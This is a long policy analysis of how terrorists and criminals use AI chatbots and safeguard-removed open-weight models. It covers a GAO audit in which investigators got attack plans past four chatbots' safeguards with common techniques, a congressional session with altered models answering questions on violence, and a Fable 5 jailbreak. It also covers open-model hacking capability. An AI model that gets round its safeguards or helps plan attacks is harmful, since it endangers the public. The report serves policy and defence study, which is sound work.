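In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, published a stricter count that left out the much more common use of AI for propaganda. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It analysed twelve plots in detail.

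The tracker's total is more than twice as high, probably in large part because it also covers other continents and mass violence of any kind. Both counts support the claim that some plotters use AI to prepare attacks, and suggest that known cases of such use are a small part of terrorism as a whole. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in the European Union alone in 2025.

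It is harder to tell from the ICCT's count which kind of model plotters prefer. All twelve plots involved chatbots, but a chatbot can run on a company's servers or on the plotter's own computer. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the planning but have not disclosed which model.

An earlier review by Clara Broekaert and a co-author examined plots and attacks from 2025 and found that terrorists were increasingly using commercial language models for planning as well as propaganda, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This finding fits the cases in which the tool is known.

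### Las Vegas, New Delhi, Pirkkala and New York

A man who died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and tactics, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. An Israeli teenager also used ChatGPT in one of the early 2025 cases that the Middle East Media Research Institute collected, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025).

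Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before that November's deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). This doesn't establish that the bomb-makers followed the chatbot's advice, or that they couldn't have built the bomb without it.

A 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used a chatbot to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack. Press reports in March 2026 identified the chatbot as ChatGPT. In June 2025, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. He claimed to have "used AI" to help make it, but Wells does not name the model.

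Wells reviewed the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases together and concluded that no public case appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been difficult to get otherwise. He also doubted whether at least two of the three were terrorism. His article appeared in September 2025, two months before the Red Fort explosion, and relied on public accounts, which seldom include the chatbot's responses.

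### What former Boko Haram members described

Most of these cases became public through an attack or an arrest. Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at Cambridge, instead conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both of the group's main factions had used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning, keeping operations secret and reviewing missions afterwards.

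They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The first four are closed. DeepSeek and Meta have both published weights, but anyone using either company's chatbot still sends requests to that company's servers. So these accounts don't describe members running a model privately, and they don't mention removing safeguards.

In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that her interviewees said they had begun using AI years earlier. Their accounts contradict Wells's 2025 view that terrorists were adopting it slowly and piecemeal. Until her study, researchers had mostly inferred such use from traces in online forums and Telegram groups, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Fighters in rural Nigeria who don't post about their methods would leave few such traces.

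Interviews have their own weaknesses. Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and the 27 who agreed to talk to Juelich may not be typical of the group. She had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped her gain their trust but is no substitute for chat logs. She acknowledges the study's limits, and according to Small Wars Journal's summary, the help may be limited for now to planning attacks and solving practical problems.

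Her findings matter for altered models in two ways. They suggest that an armed group could get much of what it wanted from mainstream chatbots, so it would have less reason to look for anything else. They also suggest that extensive use can stay hidden from the public for years, even when it passes through companies that can keep records.

### Claims about altered models

NPR reported in May 2026 that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research what explosives it would take to destroy "Trump Tower in the U.S." The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found the message.

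This is the most direct public link between terrorism and a model described as uncensored, but it is weak. The report mentions no attack, arrest or computer, and people in such chat rooms have reasons to boast. People also use "uncensored" loosely, so the model may not have been altered. The message does show that someone in that circle knew such models existed and thought using one was worth mentioning.

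The same report describes an exchange that Alice, an AI security company, found on a cybercrime forum. One user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a program that removes them. The exchange is evidence that criminals advise each other to use altered models, but it doesn't show whether the first user took the advice or whether anyone lost money as a result. Lin and colleagues had found the same kind of interest on underground forums, though in very few listings.

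Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, says that some cybercriminals have turned to uncensored models. Its best-known example is an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2, which it cites to show that such models are easy to find. Talos shows a sample phishing email from this model but doesn't connect the model to any particular crime. It also found an uncensored model offered on a hacking forum, and says that another, whose makers market it to security teams, is popular among cybercriminals.

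Other sellers advertise models they say they built for crime. Talos tried to buy access to one. After long negotiations the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency to get past the login page. Other buyers told Talos that the seller had cheated them too. An advertisement for a criminal model is therefore poor evidence that the model exists, let alone that anyone has used it to commit a crime.

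Talos concluded that many cybercriminals prefer to jailbreak legitimate services. Running a good model at home takes a powerful computer, and buying a criminal one carries a high risk of fraud. Small models have improved, so a powerful computer is less necessary and this preference may be changing. Criminals mostly wanted help with programming, writing and research, as other users do.

Organised criminals seem to have adopted AI faster than terrorists have. Wells thinks one reason may be that criminals are pragmatic and have few ideological objections to new tools. Fraudsters also have more use than bombers for a faster way of writing, which does little to help with a bombing but may let a fraudster earn much more by sending ten times as many convincing messages.

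### Cyberattacks since September 2026

The best public evidence that criminals use open-weight models comes from Britain. On 24 November 2026, the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers use software that lets an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. Its makers designed it for people who test their own organisations' defences. The NCSC attributed the fall in attackers' costs largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's program send requests to a company's model. An illegal reseller sells access to an account that the attacker couldn't or didn't want to open.

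Attackers reportedly used one of these programs to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. But the agency also described "an uplift in capability", because the software works faster and searches more thoroughly than a person, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run at scale. Attackers can therefore do more with existing methods. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen.

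The NCSC did not say whether anyone had altered the open models, and the attackers may not have needed to, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both attempted hacking work in CAISI's tests without alteration. The NCSC's account is therefore much stronger evidence about the risk of publishing capable models than about the risk of removing their safeguards.

It also doesn't give the share of attacks that relied on open models rather than resold access to closed ones. If most attackers were buying resold access, better checks on resellers might do more good than any restriction on publishing weights.

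### Which cases become known

| Model used | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Closed chatbot | The Las Vegas explosion, the Pirkkala stabbing, the Israeli teenager, the Red Fort cell and most of the tools that former Boko Haram members named |
| Unaltered open-weight model | No named attack. Boko Haram members used DeepSeek and Meta AI through the companies' own services |
| Altered model | No verified attack. One claim in a pro-ISIS chat room, advice on a cybercrime forum, and Cisco Talos's general observations |
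| Unknown | New York and Montreal. The attacks that the NCSC described involved open models or resold access, in unknown proportions |

A case reaches the public only if someone discovers the plot, finds that the plotter used AI, identifies the model and publishes the fact. Several of these steps are easier when the plotter used a closed service, so these cases do not establish that closed chatbots are the main danger or that altered models matter little.

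OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting in Canada, and a victim's family is now suing the company for not telling the police, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). The lawsuit could force OpenAI to make more of its records public. If the attacker had run a model at home, no company could have noticed the activity or been sued for failing to report it.

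How strongly a lack of reported cases suggests a lack of misuse depends on how often investigators would identify and publish the model used. Suppose that ten plotters have used altered models on their own computers. If investigators would identify and publish the model in half of such cases, the chance of hearing about none of the ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that no such group existed. If they would do so in only one case in ten, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a lack of reports would be weak evidence. Nobody has measured the real rate.

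The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that altered models are safe. It is no evidence that they are doing harm, because there would also be few known cases if hardly any plotters used them. Treating the lack of cases as a sign that offenders hide their use well makes the claim of harm impossible to disprove.

There are good reasons to think that use in terrorist plots really is uncommon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (2026), Uri Klempner, who works for Alice, argues that each extra effort makes some would-be attackers give up, and that switching to an open-weight model and learning to remove its safeguards takes considerable effort. His rule of thumb is that about half drop out each time the effort doubles. Thousands of models can be downloaded with their safeguards already removed, which weakens the argument. But even downloading one is more trouble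 than typing a question into an app already on the plotter's phone, and the answers may be worse. DW reported that extremists have even split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

The bias also varies by crime. A company hit by a cyberattack can find traces of it on its own machines, no matter where the attacker's model ran, which is one reason the NCSC could notice a rise. Those traces may identify the attacking software but not the model behind it. Altered models are probably most useful for fraud, which may also be the crime in which investigators are least likely to detect them, because the victim of a scam letter has only the letter, and its wording rarely reveals which model wrote it.

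### What a seized computer could establish

Running a model privately keeps the conversation away from a company, but the computer may still hold the model file, the program that ran it and sometimes the conversations themselves. If police seize the computer, they may learn more from it than from a suspect's vague statement about having "used AI".

Examiners can identify a suspect's model by calculating a digital fingerprint from the file's contents and comparing it with those of published models. A match with a known altered copy would show that the suspect had that copy. A mismatch with the developer's original would be weaker evidence that the safeguards had been removed, because compressing a model to fit on a home computer also changes the fingerprint. Examiners could then test whether the model still refuses prohibited requests.

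Possessing an altered model is weak evidence of using it for a crime, because most people who download one probably have lawful reasons. Saved conversations would be much better evidence. Investigators could use their dates to tell whether a suspect consulted the model before or after settling on a plan, and could compare the model's answers with what the suspect did. They might find that the suspect ignored the advice, or that it was wrong.

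If investigators had the conversations, they could also measure how much removing the safeguards had helped the suspect by putting the same questions to the original model. If it answered just as fully, the alteration had made no difference to those answers. If it refused, they could check whether a web search or a closed chatbot would have given the same help. No public case has yet included such a comparison, which would do more to settle the argument between Harris and Zuckerberg than another thirty cases described only as involving AI.

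Some evidence will always be missing. A suspect may have deleted the conversations, or run the model on a rented server, in which case the hosting company would have any records. Even a complete log can't prove what the suspect would have done without the model.

Courts could make more of this public. Prosecutors who rely on a suspect's use of AI have to produce evidence of it, and the defence can challenge their account of which model the suspect used and how much it helped. But the man in Las Vegas died and will never stand trial. The suspects in Pirkkala, Israel and Montreal were all teenagers, and courts in many countries restrict what anyone may publish about defendants that young.

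## Why governments treat shared bypass methods as a security threat

Security agencies can't wait for a court to establish how an attacker used a model, because a warning is only useful before the attack. They have to judge the danger from people's capabilities and apparent intentions. In the United States, the public record of these judgements runs from a 2024 guidance note, mostly about propaganda, to a 2026 audit of attack planning.

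Officials and reporters often use "jailbroken" both for a model whose weights somebody has altered and for an ordinary chatbot that somebody has tricked. People can share either kind of bypass.

### The first warnings

On 6 May 2024 the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center issued joint guidance for police and other public safety officials. The guidance, the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Violent Extremists' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists ways extremists might use AI, including planning or training with "instructional chatbots". Most of its advice covers spotting fakes, such as a cloned voice or a picture of a person with too many limbs. It doesn't mention jailbreaks or altered models, and it states that it is not a response to a specific threat.

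The agencies reported that, as of April 2024, extremists were mainly using AI to produce and spread content. But some groups were already teaching each other about AI. In August 2023 an ISIS-aligned technical support group shared an Arabic guide to protecting privacy while using an AI content generator, and in February 2024 a group supporting al-Qaeda launched a workshop on AI skills. These examples show extremists sharing know-how about AI, but not ways around safeguards.

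Homeland Security warnings reported by Wired came closer to that, describing extremists who shared access to hacked chatbots. "Hacked" could mean a stolen account, a jailbreak or an altered model. A stolen account gives access to a chatbot that still refuses harmful requests, and the company can close the account. A jailbreak works until the company blocks it, while an altered model keeps working indefinitely. An agency would need to know which of these the extremists were sharing before it could choose a remedy.

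### Altered models in front of Congress

On 22 April 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried altered models in a closed session run by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Homeland Security research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. According to NCITE (2026), its students and the members asked the models about attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models gave detailed answers without refusing. One of the session's leaders was Samuel Hunter, the scientist who told NPR that police might use such models to simulate attacks.

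The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a press release that reprints Politico's report, also describes a test from the centre's research in which users asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the one altered to remove them gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, told reporters that a model had taken less than three seconds to answer his question about kidnapping one of his colleagues.

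The session gave legislators good evidence that altered models exist, are easy to get and will answer almost anything, but much less evidence that the answers were any good, since the three-second figure measures only speed. Another member, Gabe Evans, said the models had answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. A fluent answer brings a user no closer to having the material for one, and governments with their own physicists and large budgets have tried to build a bomb and failed.

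The committee also wrote that extremists are "increasingly turning to" models without safeguards, citing the centre's latest findings. The press release gives no figures. The public evidence on actual offenders is mostly one boast in a chat room and some advice on a crime forum, which is too little to establish a trend.

### The audit of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress, to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November 2026, covers the four most used chatbots in April of that year: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four are closed, so the audit is evidence about jailbreaks and bears only indirectly on altered models.

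Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans with a method and specific targets, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards were triggered, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They judged the plans workable after checking them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

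That check makes the audit much stronger evidence than the session in Congress, but the audit also has limits. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the test once on each chatbot and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. Four successes in four attempts suggest that people with these investigators' skill would succeed fairly often, probably at least 40% of the time. One attempt per chatbot is too few to tell whether one company's safeguards are better than another's.

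GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. It is concerned that the chatbots assembled it into workable plans within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. GAO describes prompting the chatbots and verifying the results, but not comparing them with the work of a team using a search engine, so the time saved is a judgement, not a measurement. RAND did include teams without a model in its earlier exercise on biological attacks, and found no clear difference in quality between their plans and those of teams with one.

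If a determined person can get a bombing plan from an ordinary chatbot, an altered model adds less to the threat than the session in Congress might suggest. But the investigators had to work around refusals and risk losing their accounts, and a user of an altered model does not. The audit did not measure how many real plotters would have given up at the first refusal.

### Between an answer and a threat

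A model's answer contributes to a threat only if someone who intends harm gets it, it is accurate enough to use, and it helps more than whatever that person would have used instead. The official record covers some of these conditions better than others.

| Source | Models | Were the answers checked? | Comparison with other sources of help | Evidence about real offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, May 2024 | None tested | Not applicable | None | Some, mostly about propaganda |
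| Session in Congress, April 2026 | Altered models, plus one with safeguards | No check reported | A model that refused | A claim of growing use, without figures |
| Audit, released November 2026 | Four closed chatbots | Yes, by research, surveillance and experts | A judgement about time saved | None, because investigators played the attackers |

Hassan said, according to ABC News, that a terrorist with real plans for an attack could use the same information to kill. Her statement is conditional, and the audit supports only the part about the information. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that misuse "represents a growing risk to our nation", but a single round of tests in one spring can't show that the risk is growing.

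An agency can still reasonably act on evidence that falls short of proof. It should ask whether chatbots help people plan attacks on the grid before one succeeds. But a demonstration mainly justifies looking for offenders and fixing the fault it exposed, and a lasting restriction on everyone who uses a technology needs a fuller argument.

### The security argument

That fuller argument is roughly as follows. Copying a bypass method or an altered model is easy, so one skilled person's work can reach thousands of others. Nobody can recall or repair published weights, or easily see what people do with them on their own machines. Open-weight models gain dangerous capabilities soon after closed ones do. Some of the people who get the open-weight models intend harm. Publishing a sufficiently capable model therefore gives some dangerous people an ability that no government can later take away.

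Any downloaded file can be copied easily, kept indefinitely and used in private. These properties make a model a security problem only if it can do something dangerous and somebody wants to use it that way. Most of the disagreement is therefore about capability and intent, although the three properties also have exceptions.

### Copying is cheap, but jailbreaks wear out

Altered models spread by copying. 10a Labs counted more than two compressed copies for every original, most of them made by a handful of accounts. A jailbreak is even easier to pass on, since it may be just a piece of text.

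The more widely a jailbreak circulates, the more likely the company is to see and block it, so a criminal with a good one has a reason to keep it private. Sharing an altered model, however, does not make it less effective.

In practice, jailbreaks keep working for longer than this suggests. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators found that common techniques still worked on four of the world's best-known chatbots. Companies evidently don't, or can't, block every method they know about. The companies behind the four chatbots told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards, so the same techniques may work less well today. They made those changes for all their users at once, which a publisher can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

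Running a model costs more than copying it, though not much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But anyone who pays a company to run the model is visible to that company, and a private server large enough for these models costs far more than a subscription.

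### Withdrawing a closed model: Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly have a closed model withdrawn. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and a less capable model answered requests that touched on certain subjects, including some in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was for a small group of people who defend computer networks and infrastructure.

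Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration in which someone used the method to find a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, names OpenAI's GPT-5.5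 as one. The company also said that in thousands of hours of testing before the launch, some of it with the US and British governments, no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

Anthropic made the same argument about marginal risk that Zuckerberg had made about Llama 2. It fairly describes the flaws found in the demonstration, but a demonstration shows only the minimum a method can do. Someone more skilled might have used the same jailbreak to find unknown flaws. Anthropic's point about universal jailbreaks partly answers this concern, since a narrow method would help such a person less.

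It is fairly clear that the jailbreak prompted the order's controls, as Poireault (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It is much less clear how widely the jailbreak had been shared. The demonstration shows that somebody had a working method and that the government knew of it, but it does not show that criminals were passing it around. Most of the public information about the government's reasons also comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor.

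The order was also poorly suited to the problem, because export controls restrict foreigners and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well. It stopped Americans only because Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, including the network defenders it had made Mythos 5 for.

Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The episode had lasted eighteen days. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and Poireault reports that it blocks the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases".

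Every step of this depended on Anthropic holding the weights. Zhipu could not have done the same for copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded. The premise that nobody can recall or repair published weights is therefore true almost by definition.

The permanence of released models matters less for some dangers than for others. Governments worry little about the copies of Llama 2 still in circulation because the model was weak. Software owners can fix the flaws a model finds, so a hacking model from 2026 may be much less useful against well-maintained networks in 2029. Advice on making a pathogen doesn't go out of date in that way.

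Some users have good reasons to value the permanence of open weights. AISI's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists as one benefit that a provider can't change or withdraw a model people depend on. Anthropic's customers had just experienced that kind of disruption.

### Who can see the misuse

The operator of a closed model can see what its users ask. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News. If they had run an altered model on their own computer, Anthropic would not have seen their requests.

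Developers cannot monitor downloaded copies, which AISI describes as running on private systems "beyond monitoring", but other people may still notice signs of misuse. Police can seize a computer, and a cyberattack can leave traces that its victim can find. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in June 2026 investigators uncovered an operation in which AI agents tested malicious code against security products to find ways of avoiding detection. The investigators could work out what the agents had been assigned to do.

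The difference is largely timing. An operator may notice a plot while the user is still asking questions, but police and victims usually find evidence after the attack or fraud has happened. The delay matters more for a bombing than for a fraud, where there may be time to trace the money and warn other victims.

A closed service's provider can also see a request without stopping the person who made it. GAO's investigators set off the safeguards of all four chatbots and still got their plans. Former Boko Haram members described using closed services extensively, and the public knew nothing about this use for years. Private use is hard to see, but a fair comparison should recognize that closed services don't catch everyone either.

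### Four to seven months behind

Governments have measured the premise about capability better than the others, at least for hacking. In its July analysis, AISI used two kinds of test to work out how many months or years the latest open-weight models were behind closed ones. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those requiring an expert with more than ten years' experience. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from beginning to end without human help. The best known of these takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

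| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's model falls outside that range on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the leaders in hacking. The estimate therefore describes the best open-weight model available, which is reasonable because an attacker can choose the best one.

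AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. But the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the absolute scores overstate what any model, open or closed, could do to a well-run company.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag measures how quickly open-weight models matched the hacking ability of last winter's closed models. In April 2026, two newer closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. It also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the estimate shouldn't be used for biology.

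### Kimi K3 and the gap in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but fell well short of the best American models.

In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In tests on 41 recent flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that let it run any code it chose, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did better on the easier stages, and its overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

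The American models were tested with their companies' extra safeguards switched off, but the public versions have those safeguards on. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, which attempted all of this work despite its safeguards, than from a public American model, even though the American model is more capable without the extra safeguards.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but in one of its ten attempts it took over the whole simulated network. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding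 at least once. Repeated failures would alert a company that was monitoring its network, but many small businesses don't monitor theirs.

The assessment was preliminary, and problems with Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the institutes to a selection of tests. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on the browser flaws alone. Still, the shortfall is too large to be explained by the small number of tests. In July 2026, open-weight models had not caught up with the best closed ones at hacking.

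The shortfall gave only brief protection. GLM-5.3, which came after these tests, did almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview when Fasano and colleagues set both to attack a browser component. Mythos Preview dates from April, so on that one measure an open-weight model came close to it within about eight months. The premise holds for hacking if "soon" means well within a year.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. People with access to the best closed models can find and fix software flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. The lag only helps if the fixes are made in time, and a hospital that takes a year to replace its software would not finish in four months.

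### Some recipients intend harm

Altered models have been downloaded millions of times, so at least one recipient almost certainly means harm. The same was true of the telephone, so this alone doesn't show how serious the threat is. To judge that, a government needs to know how many such people there are, what they could do with the model, and what would have stopped them without it.

Criminals who can get what they want from a commercial service may have no reason to use an altered model. GAO gives the example of a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 for a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. The attack relied mainly on stolen passwords and poor security, and the attacker didn't need an altered model. Published weights give such an attacker little extra help unless commercial services get much better at refusing. If they do, altered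 models become more attractive, so the level of concern about open weights should depend partly on how well closed models are protected.

Shared bypass methods would most help people who have a dangerous aim and some skill, and whom a closed service would refuse, ban or report. A terrorist trying to make a biological weapon probably fits that description better than a fraudster does. Such people are very rare, so agencies have to weigh a small chance of great harm with almost no past cases to learn from.

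Stating expectations in advance can make that judgement more disciplined. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author. The paper makes nine predictions about how such an attack may happen, worded so that events could prove them wrong. The 2024 guidance mostly listed what extremists "may" do, so later events could not have contradicted it.

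## What governments and companies have done about open weights

The US Commerce Department considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Joe Biden had asked for its advice in an executive order the previous October. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) drew on 332 public comments and responded in July with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

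### The test NTIA used

NTIA considered only marginal risks, which had to meet three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, other existing technology and smaller AI models. It also had to come from future models and exceed the risk from models already published, because restricting a new model achieves little if people already have an equally dangerous one.

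The third condition makes it hard to justify stopping any particular release, even one of the small steps towards danger that Wallace and colleagues warned about. NTIA wrote that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another, but its three conditions don't account for the combined effect of many small steps.

NTIA preferred monitoring mainly because nobody could measure the risk of models that didn't exist yet. It also found that no existing model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. This finding was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, when RAND's planning exercise had just found no clear benefit from using a model. NTIA acknowledged that if the government waited, the evidence for a restriction might appear only after somebody had released a dangerous model.

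NTIA advised the government to look for early warnings by choosing indicators and thresholds, tracking what closed models could do, and measuring how long open-weight models took to catch up. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures. NTIA did not say how capable a model would have to be to trigger these measures.

The report also covered only models with at least 10 billion weights, which excludes the most common size of altered model, about 8 billion. NTIA conceded that smaller models were improving and might come to match larger ones.

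### A safety review for closed models only

The Trump administration was friendlier to open weights. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) made encouraging them federal policy.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or permit to publish models. The order doesn't distinguish between open-weight and closed models.

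Officials made that distinction two months later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework they showed companies on 4 August applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It specified that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Fortune (2026) reported that excluding open models might benefit companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

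The White House may since have changed its mind. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing Wired, reported that the administration was preparing to include open models in its testing framework once they reached the frontier. But it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which version was in force.

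The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exclusion. It argued that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. These differences are real, but they are a better argument for reviewing open models first, because Anthropic could fix Fable 5 after its launch, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can fix it only before release. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) noted that the exclusion seems to cover American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones.

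Including open models would still have achieved little while the review was voluntary, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones and have little reason to submit them to the US government. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models.)

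### Should Americans be allowed to use Chinese models?

The release of Kimi K3 in July started a separate argument about whether to ban Chinese models. Officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and restrictions on government purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organisations.

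On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, the fullest official case against the Chinese models. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

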